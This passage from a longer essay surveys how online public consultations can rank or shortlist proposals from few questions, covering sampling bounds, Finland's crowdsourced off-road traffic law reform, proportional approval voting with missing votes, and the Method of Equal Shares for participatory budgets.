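The number of questions grows roughly as m/ε⁴, and 1/ε⁴ is 160,000 at ε = 0.05. Lee and colleagues don't give the constants. If they were all 1, the full formula would require about 1.9 billion comparisons for 100 proposals, whereas having 10,000 participants each compare every pair would take only 49.5 million. The result matters for very large groups, or as evidence that the number of questions needn't grow with the number of participants.

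Later researchers have tried to choose the pairs more carefully. Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026), in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, also assume that a Condorcet winner exists. A proposal that loses heavily to even one rival can't be the winner, and a few questions about that pair are enough to eliminate it. Their procedure looks for such pairs, so the number of questions depends on how hard they are to find and how much checking the convener wants afterwards.

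A convener who wants the result of every pairwise contest has to sample voters on every pair. *Deliberation via Matching* (2025), which studies a procedure for pairing people who disagree about two proposals, gives a total on the order of m² log m sampled voters for m proposals. The Borda method needs only m log m questions because it doesn't have to determine the winner of any single contest.

### Few questions or a provable winner

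Random sampling avoids the lower bounds by giving up something they assume. Conitzer and Sandholm proved theirs even for nondeterministic procedures, so they apply even to a convener who already knows all the votes and only has to collect enough answers to convince a sceptic. Such a set of answers is called a certificate. Service and Adams used the same kind of proof, so their bound covers certificates too.

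Lee and colleagues' method does not produce a certificate, a set of answers that proves which proposal won. If a convener publishes all 664,000 answers from 10,000 participants choosing among 100 proposals, a sceptic can recount them. But participants would have left nearly 99% of the 49.5 million possible questions unanswered, and the sceptic can fill in the missing answers so that another proposal wins. The convener can only reply that such a result would be very unlikely if the questions were really drawn at random. A dishonest convener could pair a favoured proposal mostly with weak ones without falsifying any answers.

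The number of questions each participant has to answer grows in proportion to m if the public insists on proof, but it can grow with log m if the public trusts the draw. Lee and colleagues present this as a point about honesty in government.

Shah and Yu (2026), in *The Art of Calling the Winner by Asking Just Enough Questions*, ask each person for their favourite proposal, then their next favourite, and so on, stopping once no further answers could change the winner. They compare the number of answers collected with the minimum that would have been enough for someone who knew all the votes in advance. Their main procedure collects answers for one rank before moving to the next, and stops asking people who have already named every proposal that can still win.

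For the Borda count with m ≥ 5 proposals, a second procedure never asks more than 20√m times the minimum number of questions. Asking everyone for a full ranking never takes more than about m times the minimum, so the second procedure's guarantee is better only above 400 proposals. For any rule that always elects the Condorcet winner, every procedure can need a constant multiple of m times the minimum. In Shah and Yu's example, nearly half of the participants rank the two leading proposals in the last two places, and the winner depends on two people in this group who put those proposals in the opposite order from the others. Someone who knows the votes can go straight to these two people, but the convener has to question nearly everyone in the group almost to the end of their lists.

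The level-by-level procedure did much better on real votes. On more than 7,000 sets of complete rankings from PrefLib, a public library of preference data, it typically used about twice the minimum number of answers, with no clear increase for longer lists. But that can still be a lot. If the Borda winner among 100 proposals wins 75% of its comparisons, proving that it won takes at least 25 answers per participant on average. For each answer, participants also have to look through the whole list for their next favourite, which is much more work than choosing between two proposals.

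### Matching the question to the rule

Some voting rules can't be computed from short questions, however many the convener asks. *Computing Voting Rules with Elicited Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Hossain and Tucker-Foltz, 2024) shows this with pairs of electorates that give the same answers. In the smallest case, 50 participants rank three proposals A > B > C and another 50 rank them C > B > A. In a second electorate, 50 rank them B > A > C and 50 rank them C > A > B. Every pairwise vote in both electorates is a 50–50 tie, but A is the favourite of half the participants in the first and of nobody in the second.

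They prove that asking participants to rank more proposals at a time doesn't help identify the proposal with the most first places, unless each question includes every proposal. With 200 proposals, a convener could know exactly how the public ranks every set of 199 and still be unable to tell which has the most first places. Instant runoff has the same problem. The Borda count, Copeland's rule and Kemeny's rule can work from pairwise comparisons. A convener who shows each participant only part of the list can therefore promise to find the Borda winner, at least approximately, but not the proposal with the most first places.

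Approval voting also works when each participant sees only some of the proposals, because a proposal's approval rate depends only on answers about that proposal. By an argument like Lee and colleagues', if about 1,660 randomly chosen participants vote on each of 100 proposals, all the estimated approval rates will be within five percentage points of the true ones with 95% probability. That takes 166,000 votes, or about 17 from each of 10,000 participants. This guarantee doesn't apply to Polis, because its routing doesn't show each proposal to a random sample of participants.

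Another way to ask fewer questions is to look for a proposal that no group can block, instead of the most popular one. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) do this in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*. For example, a group with 30% of the participants can block a proposal if all its members prefer more than 70% of the alternatives to it. The convener draws a random sample of proposals, and randomly chosen participants take turns striking out the one they like least until one is left. The number of questions depends on the margin of error, ε, and the chance of failure, but not on how many people or proposals there are.

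At ε = 0.2 and a 5% chance of failure, Chooi and colleagues' formula still requires about 2,400 proposals and almost as many participants. The first participant has to find the worst of all 2,400 proposals. If participants compared proposals in pairs instead, they would have to answer about 2.9 million questions in total. Chooi and colleagues intended the proposals to be statements written by language models, which can supply as many as the convener wants, and they tested the method on simulated preferences.

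Zimet, Alouf-Heffetz and Talmon (2026), in *Query-Based Committee Selection*, test how closely they can approximate the set of proposals with the highest Borda scores using a fixed number of questions. In simulations, asking participants to refine their preferences within groups of proposals worked better than other types of question.

The number of questions falls most when the proposals have a natural order, such as possible speed limits. De Panafieu and colleagues show that if everyone has a preferred limit and likes others less the further they are from it, the amount of information instant runoff needs from participants falls from n(log m)² to n log m. For approval votes, *Multiwinner Voting with Interval Preferences under Incomplete Information* (2025) assumes that each person accepts everything between a lower and an upper bound. Questions such as "Are all the limits you would accept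 between 40 and 60?" then reveal all of a participant's approvals after about log m answers on average, compared with m answers for going through the whole list. A list as mixed as Bowling Green's has no such order, but the options for a single clause that sets a fee, an age limit or a noise level often do.

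## The Finnish off-road traffic law as a test

Lee and colleagues had helped run a consultation on a real law, so they could test random sampling on its votes. Finland's Off-Road Traffic Act of 1995 governs where and how fast people may drive snowmobiles and all-terrain vehicles (ATVs). Finland had about 100,000 registered snowmobile owners and 20,000 ATV owners at the time, according to Participedia's *Crowdsourcing Off-Road Traffic Laws in Finland* (2013).

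An earlier government had sent parliament a reform bill in 2010, but the bill expired, mainly because of a dispute over new routes. Under the 1995 act, officials approve a route if they see a need for it, whereas the bill would have let anyone create one within environmental rules. The bill's text on the Parliament of Finland website also provides for ATV routes and moves approval of route plans from municipalities to regional state offices.

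The Ministry of the Environment and parliament's Committee for the Future reopened the question online in January 2013. In the preface to the official report, *Crowdsourced off-road traffic law experiment in Finland* (Aitamurto, Landemore and colleagues, 2014), the committee names Iceland's crowdsourced constitution as an inspiration and remarks that it failed. Aitamurto, Landemore and colleagues also designed and moderated much of the process, so most of what is known about the case comes from people who had a stake in it.

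### Problems, solutions and evaluation

From January to March 2013, participants described problems with off-road traffic under ten headings that researchers and civil servants had chosen, or under headings of their own. About 700 people registered, and they posted 340 ideas and conversation starters, wrote 2,600 comments and cast 19,000 votes. Many participants misunderstood the existing law.

From March to June, participants proposed solutions, and moderators pressed them for detail and passed on answers from the ministry. By the end of June, the two stages had produced about 500 ideas, 4,000 comments and 24,000 votes. Only about a fifth of registered users were active in the discussion.

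Participants could vote for whatever they liked and could open several accounts, so the organizers didn't use the 24,000 votes as the ranking. Researchers and officials merged duplicates and sorted the material into 240 proposals on 41 topics. Then 308 people evaluated the proposals on a website that David Lee built. The website selected what each person saw.

One topic was how the law should treat a new route when the landowner objects. Its five proposals ranged from giving the landowner an absolute right of refusal to allowing a route whenever somebody needs one. About half of the topics had four proposals or fewer, and the two largest had fifteen.

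Each participant received about 84 tasks: 44 ratings from one to five stars, 25 pairwise comparisons and 15 rankings. The software assigned them at random, with probabilities that depended on the size of the topic:

- It asked for a rating of each proposal with probability 18%.
- It asked about each pair with a probability that fell from 30% in topics of two proposals to 2% in topics of more than five.
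- In topics of five or more, half of the participants ranked a random half of the proposals. In topics of seven or more, half of the remaining participants ranked three.

The exceptions were three topics that everyone ranked in full. Two were lists of eleven subject areas, which participants ordered by importance and by the importance they expected others to give them.

The 308 participants supplied 13,300 ratings and 72,003 "effective" comparisons, a count that includes every pair a ranking implies. These totals are almost exactly what 308 people would produce by completing every task, so the figure of 308 probably leaves out anyone who gave up partway.

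Sorting the 240 proposals into topics reduced the number of possible pairs to compare from 28,680 to 860, so there was less need for a clever voting method. The drawback was that the ministry received 41 short rankings instead of one long one and had to rely on the people who drew up the topics.

More than 90% of the evaluators were men, and they tended to live in northern Finland and ride snowmobiles for fun, according to Aitamurto, Landemore and colleagues (2013), in *Seven lessons from the crowdsourced law reform in Finland*. The people who had submitted ideas were more evenly spread by region and opinion. A clustering algorithm, which groups people by how they voted, picked out a minority with more women and more sympathy for landowners. The organizers conclude that minority voices "were not lost", but this holds only for readers who look at the clusters, because the snowmobile riders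 outvote everyone else in a Borda count over all 308 evaluators.

### Replaying the votes

Lee and colleagues replayed the evaluation to find out how many comparisons the ministry could have done without. For each topic, they calculated every proposal's share of wins among all the comparisons collected and treated these shares as the true result. They then shuffled the comparisons and counted them one at a time, as if the convener were asking random people about random pairs, and tracked the error ε as they went. They repeated this 100 times per topic and recorded how many comparisons it took for the average error to fall to 0.05 and to 0.1.

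Plotted against the number of proposals in the topic, x, the results lie close to two straight lines:

comparisons for an error of 0.05 ≈ 191x − 517

comparisons for an error of 0.1 ≈ 84x − 228

For fifteen proposals, the first line gives 2,348 comparisons, or fewer than eight for each of the 308 participants. In one run on a topic with five proposals, the order matched the full result after 281 comparisons, when the error was still 0.1. The lines can't hold for the smallest topics, since both give a negative number of comparisons for two proposals.

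Lee and colleagues then extended their fitted lines to 100 proposals and divided the result by 1,000 participants. By this estimate, each participant would need to make 18.6 comparisons for an error of 0.05, or 8.2 for an error of 0.1. Their theorem requires 664 for the smaller error. Nobody has carried out such a consultation, and the lines were fitted to topics with at most fifteen proposals, so the estimates extrapolate to nearly seven times that number.

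Part of the gap between 19 and 664 exists because the two numbers are based on different error criteria. The theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.05 in 95% of cases, whatever the participants think. The lines show when the average error reaches 0.05, and many individual runs would have a larger error.

The lines show a more serious flaw in the replay. Random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it should take four times as many comparisons, but the first line rises only 2.3 times as fast as the second.

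The likely reason is that each replay drew from a limited pool of comparisons and measured its error against the same pool. Once a replay has used the whole pool, its error must be zero, even if the pool misrepresents the participants. In the 38 topics that not everyone ranked in full, the pool held only about 15% of the comparisons that the 308 people could have made. Under the assignment rules, a topic of fifteen proposals collected about 5,200 comparisons, and the line reaches an error of 0.05 after using nearly half of them.

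The five-proposal topic that everyone ranked is a useful check because its true result is known. In the single run that Lee and colleagues show, the error settled below 0.05 after 764 comparisons, compared with the 438 predicted by the line.

Ordinary sampling theory gives a better estimate for 100 proposals. If the proposals are about evenly matched, a proposal's share after N random comparisons typically misses its true value by about √(1/(100N)). The error ε is 50 times the largest of the 100 misses, and the largest is usually about 2.75 times the typical one. Therefore

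ε ≈ 50 × 2.75 × √(1/(100N))

and ε = 0.05 requires N ≈ 76,000. That is 76 comparisons from each of 1,000 participants, four times the published figure. An error of 0.1 takes about 19 each instead of 8.

This is still about a ninth of the number the theorem requires, so the Finnish data support the claim that real consultations need far fewer answers than the worst case. But a convener who planned for 19 comparisons per person would get an error of about 0.1, not 0.05. The calculation also assumes that people answer as carefully about 100 proposals as they did about five or fifteen, which the Finnish evaluation could not test.

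### Rankings take less time than pairs

The website also recorded how long each task took. Some participants apparently left the browser open and walked away, so Lee and colleagues used medians and quartiles instead of averages. In the rankings they tested, which had up to eight proposals, each extra proposal added about 11 seconds.

To compare tasks of different sizes, they divided the time each task took by the information gained. A pairwise comparison gives one bit, and a ranking of k proposals gives log₂(k!) bits. The table is based on their fitted line for the time, 11.07k − 5.5 seconds.

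| Proposals ranked | Seconds | Comparisons implied | Bits | Seconds per bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17 | 1 | 1 | 16.6 |
| 3 | 28 | 3 | 2.6 | 10.7 |
| 4 | 39 | 6 | 4.6 | 8.5 |
| 6 | 61 | 15 | 9.5 | 6.4 |

Lee and colleagues estimate that ranking proposals, rather than comparing them in separate pairs, saves 33% per bit for three proposals, 48% for four and 63% for six. Much of the saving probably comes from less reading, since a participant reads six proposals to rank them but thirty to compare them in fifteen separate pairs.

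A participant would need about 21 minutes to answer 76 comparisons one at a time, longer than most people stay on a consultation website. Five rankings of six proposals contain 75 comparisons and take about five minutes. But the 15 comparisons in a ranking overlap, since anyone who puts A above B and B above C must also put A above C. Matching the 76 bits of information from the separate comparisons would take eight rankings, or about eight minutes.

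Differences between topics may also have affected the times, because the software gave long rankings only in large topics. The people it timed cared enough about snowmobiles to work through about 84 tasks, and casual visitors who would compare a single pair might abandon a ranking of six.

### The quality of the discussion

Aitamurto and Landemore (2016), in *Crowdsourced Deliberation*, studied the first two stages, when participants were arguing but not yet ranking. They asked whether the exchanges counted as democratic deliberation, which they define as a public exchange of arguments among free and equal people, with at least some critical listening. They concluded that the exchanges did, although nobody had designed the website for deliberation.

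One of the paper's examples is a thread on age limits. A participant who had driven a tractor at six, and whose children rode snowmobiles at seven, saw no need for limits. Others replied that a snowmobile is as fast as a motorcycle and that teenage boys are often the most dangerous drivers. Participants ended up distinguishing snowmobiles from tractors, and recreation from farm work. In a second thread, on the right to open routes, nobody seems to have changed their mind.

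Aitamurto and Landemore relied on daily observation over 153 days, 40 interviews with 29 people, and a survey that 186 of the 748 registered users completed. They did not score the comments, so a reader can't tell what share of the 4,000 comments resembled the threads they quote as typical. Everyone who agreed to an interview had been active on the site, and one of the two authors was a moderator.

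The survey answers were less favorable than their conclusion. Sixty per cent felt that participants spoke with equal authority. Only 51% found the tone civil, while a third did not, and 56% said that participants made no strong effort to understand other views. But the moderators had to remove only about 20 comments for their tone.

The same researchers later used the Discourse Quality Index, a standard scoring scheme, to assess another Finnish consultation on a law about housing companies. In an interview with Policy & Internet, they called the quality of that discussion "pretty good", but this assessment doesn't apply to the off-road traffic discussion.

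### What became of the law

The environment minister, Ville Niinistö, praised the experiment for bringing out information that ordinary drafting would have missed. The ministry was not obliged to change the law or follow the rankings, but if it chose to reform the law, it expected to have a new one ready by summer 2014. The researchers asked lawmakers to weigh the results as they would advice from experts and interest groups, and to give participants reasons for accepting or rejecting their ideas.

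The reform didn't come. Finland elected a new government in 2015, and Aitamurto and Landemore could report no progress as of early 2016.

Parliament later amended the act on narrower points. *Luonnos hallituksen esitykseksi eduskunnalle laiksi ajoneuvolain 16 ja 64 a §:n muuttamisesta* (2018), a draft on the government's project website Hankeikkuna, proposed letting heavier snowmobiles use specially designated routes. The amendment took effect on 31 December 2018, according to the legal database Finlex (2018).

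A further amendment, Finlex's *Laki maastoliikennelain muuttamisesta* (2025), mainly names a new supervising agency. It replaces wording from 2009 in eight sections, including the one on regional driving bans, so those provisions did not change during the consultation or the decade after it. The 1995 act remains in force, and there is no sign that the participants' rankings shaped either amendment.

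The change of government is one explanation. Aitamurto offers another in *Collective Intelligence in Law Reforms*, a 2016 paper that The Living Library summarizes. Aitamurto argues that the ministry did not make full use of what it received because participants submitted separate "atomic ideas", while lawmakers are accustomed to complete proposals whose parts fit together. The 41 rankings fit this explanation. A ministry that adopted the top proposal in each topic would still have had to check whether the winning rule on landowners' consent was compatible with those on routes, compensation and enforcement, and then write the bill.

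## Choosing a shortlist that does not leave out minorities

In Finland, snowmobile riders made up so many of the evaluators that they could decide the winner of almost any topic. A longer shortlist doesn't solve this problem if the same majority fills every place on it. Suppose 1,000 participants cast approval votes to choose a shortlist of ten proposals. 510 of them approve the same ten proposals (set A), and the other 490 approve a different ten (set B). Every proposal in A gets 510 votes and every proposal in B gets 490, so all ten places go to proposals from A.

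In *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022), Halpern, Kehne and colleagues raise this objection to Polis's list of most-supported proposals. Polis also picks out proposals typical of each of its opinion groups, which helps in practice but does not guarantee that minorities are represented.

### What a group is owed

Let n be the number of participants and k the number of places on the shortlist. A shortlist provides justified representation if, in every group of at least n/k participants who all approve the same proposal, at least one member approves a proposal on the list. In the example, n/k is 100. The 490 participants agree on ten proposals and none is listed, so approval voting does not provide justified representation.

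Swapping one proposal from B into the list is enough to satisfy justified representation, because all 490 people then approve something on the list. Justified representation therefore protects a group from being shut out, but 510 people could still get nine places and 490 people one.

Extended justified representation takes account of a group's size. For every whole number ℓ from 1 to k, if at least ℓ × n/k participants all approve at least ℓ proposals in common, then at least one of them must approve at least ℓ proposals on the list. The 490 qualify for ℓ = 4, which requires 400 people, but not for ℓ = 5, which requires 500. Since they all approve the same proposals, the list must include at least four from B. By the same reasoning, it must include at least five from A, and the tenth place can go to either side.

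Both definitions require only one satisfied member per group because satisfying everyone can be impossible. With nine participants and three places, any three people who agree on a proposal deserve a place. Suppose participants 1, 2 and 3 approve proposal P; 3, 4 and 5 approve Q; 5, 6 and 7 approve R; and 7, 8 and 9 approve S. Each proposal has a supporter who approves nothing else, so satisfying everyone would take four places. If the convener lists P, Q and R, participants 8 and 9 approve nothing on the list, but it still meets both definitions because participant 7, who also supports S, approves R.

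Halpern and colleagues also set a minimum for the group's average, which makes it harder for a list to pass by satisfying only one member of a large group. If a group has at least (λ + 1) × n/k members who agree on at least λ proposals, its members must approve an average of at least λ proposals on the list. For the group of 490, λ is 3.9.

### Proportional approval voting

Proportional approval voting meets both the extended test and the test on averages. Each participant gives a possible shortlist 1 point if they approve one proposal on it, 1 + 1/2 if they approve two, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 if they approve three, and so on. The rule chooses the shortlist with the highest total. The table applies the rule to the example.

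| Places for A and B | Total approvals | Proportional score | Justified representation | Extended version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 5,100 | 1,494 | no | no |
| 9 and 1 | 5,080 | 1,933 | yes | no |
| 6 and 4 | 5,020 | 2,270 | yes | yes |
| 5 and 5 | 5,000 | 2,283 | yes | yes |

The even split wins because a fifth proposal from B adds 490/5 = 98 points, while a sixth from A would add 510/6 = 85. The convener gives up only 2% of the total approvals by choosing the even split.

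The rule is hard to compute because the value of a proposal depends on what else is on the list. Approval voting can score each proposal separately, but here the convener has to compare whole lists, and there are about 19 quadrillion ways to choose ten proposals from 197. Finding the best list is NP-hard, as is computing Kemeny's rule.

A local search avoids the difficulty and keeps the guarantee. The convener starts with any list of k proposals and keeps replacing one proposal with another until no swap would raise the average score per participant by at least 1/k², or 0.01 for a list of ten. With ten places, the average score can't exceed 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10, about 2.93, so there can be at most 292 swaps. Starting from the all-A list in the example, the search reaches the even split after five swaps.

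The final list may not have the highest possible score, but it always passes the extended test. The argument has two steps:

1. Suppose a list of ten fails. Then some group of at least ℓ × n/10 people agrees on ℓ proposals, while each member approves at most ℓ − 1 of those listed. At least one of the agreed proposals must be missing from the list. Adding it as an eleventh would give each member at least 1/ℓ of a point, which raises the average over all participants by at least 0.1.
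2. Now one of the eleven has to go. A participant who approves j listed proposals would lose 1/j of a point if any one of them went, so that participant's possible losses add up to 1. Averaged over everyone, the losses from dropping each of the eleven add up to at most 1. The newcomer accounts for at least 0.1 of this, so the cheapest of the other ten costs at most 0.09. The swap gains at least 0.01, and the search would not have stopped.

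Sceptics can also use the first step to check a shortlist, however the convener chose it. For each unlisted proposal, they calculate how much adding it would raise the average score. The list passes if every increase is below 1/k. With 197 proposals and ten places, this takes 187 calculations, which anyone with the published votes can do in a spreadsheet.

### When most of the votes are missing

The check needs every participant to vote on every proposal, which doesn't happen in large consultations. In Taiwan's consultation on ride-sharing, which led to the regulation of Uber, participants voted on an average of 10.57 of the 197 proposals, or about 5%.

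Missing votes are a bigger problem for proportional approval voting than for approval voting. A convener can estimate each proposal's approval rate from separate groups of people, but proportional approval voting also depends on whether the same people approve both proposals in a pair. The convener can learn that only from participants who have voted on both. If everyone in Taiwan had voted on eleven random proposals, about three people in a thousand would have voted on any particular pair.

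A platform can predict missing votes, as the commercial platform Remesh does, but a shortlist based on predictions loses its guarantee. Halpern and colleagues instead choose the questions so that the convener collects the votes that matter. In their model, the platform asks a randomly chosen participant to approve or disapprove at most t proposals.

They first show that a plan fixed before voting starts won't work. Suppose the shortlist has two places. Half of the participants approve only proposal X, and the other half approve both Y and Z. X must be on the list, since its supporters are a large enough group to deserve one of the two places. But all three proposals have 50% approval, and the convener can tell them apart only by asking the same people about at least two of them. Otherwise the convener has to guess, and one of the three possible shortlists, Y and Z, leaves out half the participants.

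Nobody knows in advance which three of the 197 proposals will matter, so a fixed plan has to cover a large share of all 19,306 pairs. With a shortlist of six, similar examples require asking the same people about three proposals at once, and the number of question sets grows with m³, where m is the number of proposals. A computer search found examples for longer shortlists in which the number of question sets grows at least as fast as m¹¹, which is more than 10²⁵ for 197 proposals.

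One advantage of fixed plans is that no participant's votes can affect what others see, but a convener who wants a guarantee of representation has to give that up.

The adaptive method is a local search that collects votes as it goes. The platform keeps a provisional list of k proposals and shows it to each participant along with t − k others. From the answers, it estimates how much each outside proposal would add to the score. It then adds the one with the highest estimate, drops the listed proposal whose removal lowers the score least, and shows the new list to the next participants. With 197 proposals, ten places on the list (k = 10) and twenty votes per person (t = 20), each participant votes on the current ten and ten others, so it takes 19 question sets to cover every proposal outside the list once.

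Because participants have to vote on the whole provisional list, t must be larger than k. Participants in Taiwan cast an average of 10.57 votes, so a list of ten would leave each person about half a vote for new proposals. With similar participants, a convener would have to limit the shortlist to perhaps five or persuade people to stay longer.

### How many participants the guarantee needs

Halpern and colleagues first assume that the whole public answers each question set, so there is no sampling error. The method then needs on the order of mk² log k question sets. For ten places, 197 proposals and twenty votes at a time, the full formula gives at most about 5,600. No convener could put that many question sets to an entire public, so this simplified case is mainly useful for proofs.

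In the realistic case each question set goes to one random participant, and the bound grows to the order of mk⁶ log k log m. Ignoring constants, that is

197 × 10⁶ × 2.30 × 5.28 ≈ 2.4 billion

participants, each voting on twenty proposals. With the constants included and a 5% chance of failure, the theorem asks for about 600 billion.

The number of participants is so large because a useful swap may gain only 0.01 points per participant. To be sure of recognizing one, the method estimates gains to within 1/1,200 of a point, which takes about 56 million people for each of the 19 question sets. It discards these answers after every swap and starts again. Under a weaker guarantee, where groups must be twice as large to earn the same number of places, the theorem requires only about 350 million participants, but the 490 people in the opening example would be entitled to two places instead of four.

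Lindeboom, Grossi and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots*, pursue an easier goal, maximizing the number of participants who approve at least one listed proposal. They prove that a fixed plan needs on the order of m² questions to get close to the best result an efficient method can guarantee, while an adaptive plan needs roughly m. Their approach can also impose quotas, such as a maximum number of proposals on one subject. But under this goal, a list with nine places for A and one for B counts the same as an even split, since both cover everybody. They concede that the constants make some of their methods doubtful at realistic sizes, although the methods performed much better than the worst case on Polis data.

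The theorems show that adaptive questions can work in principle and that fixed ones can't, but not what a convener with a few hundred or a few thousand participants should expect.

Smaller consultations can get around this problem. In the shorter Polis conversations that Gelauff studied, participants tended to vote on nearly every proposal, so a convener could run the local search on their votes with few blanks. A convener with a budget could also pay a random sample of residents to vote on the full list. At the pace of a typical first visit to Polis, 197 votes would take about 25 minutes.

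### Tests on Polis and Reddit votes

To test the method with few participants, Halpern and colleagues improved it so that it reuses earlier votes, shows promising proposals more often, and makes a swap as soon as it has enough evidence. They ran it on 13 Polis datasets, including the Taiwanese one, each with 87 to 1,000 voters and 31 to 1,719 proposals. Each simulated participant voted on twenty proposals, and the shortlists had five, seven or ten places.

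Each list's score is 1 divided by the product of k and the most that any unlisted proposal would add to the average score. A list that scores 1 or more meets the extended test. The improved method scored at least 1 in 83% of runs and never fell below 0.75, where a group needs at most a third more members than the full test requires. The basic version often scored below 1. Approval voting did so in 38% of cases, even though it had everybody's votes on every proposal.

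The Reddit test combined votes from two American forums, one for politics in general and one for conservatives, with 608 voters and 2,135 comments. Each person voted on twenty comments, fewer than 1% of the total. Approval voting with complete votes scored 0.68. About 60% of people approved seven or more of the ten comments it chose, but about a quarter approved one or none. Under proportional approval voting with complete votes, fewer than 10% approved one or none, and the improved method came close to that result.

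This is good evidence that the worst case is far from typical, but it comes from a simulation. Most of the votes in the original data were missing, so the team filled them in with software that predicts each person's opinions from the votes of similar people. Predicted opinions are probably more regular than real ones, which would make the problem easier. On the other hand, the team removed proposals with more than 60% approval, because including them makes every group easy to satisfy. The team tuned the method's settings on a separate dataset instead of using the values in the proof, so the theorem doesn't cover the version they tested.

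Running the method live would raise two more problems. The method has to control which proposals each participant sees, but a platform such as Polis already does this with its own formula. Halpern and colleagues suggest splitting the slots or the participants between the method and the platform's formula. Proposals that arrive late may get too few votes for the guarantee to cover them, so the convener would need a submission deadline.

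### Asking people whether the summary represents them

For an MIT master's thesis, *The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations*, Venkat (2024) ran a randomized controlled trial that asked a nationally representative sample how well different summaries represented their concerns. The trial compared the summary Polis produces from its opinion groups with one from a method based on computational social choice and one based on abstract argumentation, a formal way of working out which arguments can be accepted together. The social-choice summary consistently did better than the Polis one.

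Representation rules can produce a list that is fair to every group but contradicts itself, a problem the argumentation approach addresses. *Combining Voting and Abstract Argumentation to Understand Online Discussions* (Bernreiter, Maly and colleagues, 2024) uses a Polis conversation on electoral reform in Canada as its example. It marks which of eight proposals from the conversation conflict, such as the claim that first-past-the-post elections give more stable government and the claim that proportional representation gives longer-lasting policies. Fourteen participants approved both of these. The method then builds viewpoints, which are sets of proposals that don't conflict and contain an answer to every objection to them, and picks a few that match as many participants' votes as possible.

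Lawmakers might find a coherent viewpoint easier to use than ten separate proposals, which was the difficulty Aitamurto saw in Finland. But Bernreiter and colleagues marked the conflicts by hand. In a consultation with hundreds of proposals, somebody would have to decide which pairs conflict, and that would give them a good deal of influence over the result.

Venkat's result matters because it comes from people's own judgments, not from a formula that one of the competing methods was built to satisfy. But it is only one trial, and people can feel represented by a summary without getting a fair share of the places on it. Venkat also thinks the social-choice method needs more theoretical work before it suits real consultations.

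### Adding the guarantee to an existing ranking

Many platforms already rank proposals by a score, such as approvals or civility, and may not want to give it up. Revel and colleagues, at Meta, studied how much total score a platform loses if its top k proposals must also provide justified representation. When the score is a proposal's lowest approval rate among political groups, the constrained list may reach only 1/k of the best possible total in the worst case. But if the public divides into γ groups, each with a proposal that all its members approve, giving each group's proposal a place satisfies the requirement, and the other k − γ places can go to the top scorers. The best possible total is then at most k/(k − γ) times the constrained one, or 1.33 times with eight places and two groups.

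They tested this on answers to ten questions about campus protests, from two Remesh sessions with about 300 Americans each. For each question, they chose eight comments with each of three scores, both with and without the requirement. The table shows the share of people who approved none of the eight, and the ratio of the total score without the requirement to the total score with it.

| Score | Unrepresented without the requirement | Unrepresented with it | Ratio of scores |
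|---|---|---|---|
| Number of approvals | 18% | 5% | 1.05 |
| Lowest approval among left, centre and right | 15% | 4% | 1.06 |
| Software rating the text for qualities such as respect and reasoning | 4% | 2% | 1.18 |

No question needed more than two comments to meet the requirement, which explains why the loss was small. The method also improved representation for the left, the centre and the right in most comparisons without using data on anyone's politics. This is useful to a government that can't or shouldn't collect such data, and it lets the relevant groups differ from one topic to the next. The small losses measured for the text-rating software are less certain. Remesh had predicted most of the votes, and Revel and colleagues suspect that its predictions may favour longer comments, which the software also tends to rate highly.

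Since two comments can satisfy justified representation, the requirement may not restrict which comments fill the other six places. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) therefore tests a balanced version of the requirement, in which each listed comment must represent about the same number of participants, and a further version of its own that avoids near-duplicates. It compares both with simpler rules on six of the Remesh questions.

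Choosing the most-approved comments left about as many people unrepresented as choosing at random, or more. The rules based on justified representation did best when the list had only two or three places. On somewhat longer lists, a rule that spread its choices across different opinions sometimes did better, and no rule was best on every measure. The main comparison used only the two questions where a random list of five left more than 20% of people unrepresented. The findings also held on data from a virtual citizens' assembly in the United Kingdom, where participants' votes were complete. The study reused old votes, as Revel and colleagues did, and nobody has yet tested how participants would behave if such a rule chose what they saw.

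### Whether any government has used such a rule

No government is known to have chosen a consultation's shortlist by proportional approval voting or any other rule that guarantees justified representation. In a May 2026 survey of the field, Grossi found that representative sets of proposals had been studied almost entirely in universities. Even vTaiwan, the programme behind the ride-sharing consultation, has kept to the older method. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes vTaiwan's December 2024 consultation, in which 104 people voted online, 44 attended a workshop in Taipei, and the organizers used Polis's opinion groups to prepare the discussion.

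The Bowling Green website applied 17 selection rules to votes that participants had already cast, so it needed no new routing and no change to the consultation. A ministry could start by doing the same after closing a Polis conversation, and publish the proportional list beside the list of most-approved proposals. If the two differ, officials and participants can see which groups the most-approved list left out. Some cities have gone further and used a proportional rule, the Method of Equal Shares, to decide which projects to fund.

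## Spending a public budget by proportional vote

A proportional voting rule has already decided real participatory budgets, with up to several thousand voters at a time. Participatory budgeting, in which residents propose and choose public projects, began in Porto Alegre, Brazil, in 1989. More than half of Europe's schemes are now in Poland, according to MacRae, writing for the news site Notes from Poland. Polish law requires every major city to run one with at least 0.5% of its budget, and the share is generally below 2%. Because the share is so small, councils can more easily let a vote decide how to spend it.

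### The greedy rule

Most cities count the votes with the greedy rule. It funds the project with the most votes, then the next, and so on, skipping any project that costs more than the money left. Kraiczy, Robinson and Elkind (2025), in *Streamlining Equal Shares*, point out that this rule can spend the whole budget on projects supported by the same 51% of voters, just as approval voting can fill a shortlist with one majority's proposals.

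Real votes can divide a budget disproportionately. In Warsaw in 2021, 39% of voters directed 46% of the money to cycling projects, according to the University of Warsaw. Another 4.5% voted to renovate a school running track, which was not funded although it would have taken 3.2% of the money.

### Equal Shares, step by step

Under the Method of Equal Shares, each voter controls an equal part of the budget and can spend it only on projects they voted for. With approval votes, the count goes as follows:

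1. Divide the budget equally among the voters.
2. Drop every project whose supporters together have too little money left to pay for it.
3. Split the cost of each remaining project equally among its supporters. Supporters who can't afford an equal part pay whatever they have left, and the others cover the difference.
4. Divide each project's cost by the highest amount any of its supporters would pay. The result is its effective vote count, which equals its actual number of votes if everyone can pay an equal part.
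5. Fund the project with the highest effective count, deduct the payments, and go back to step 2.

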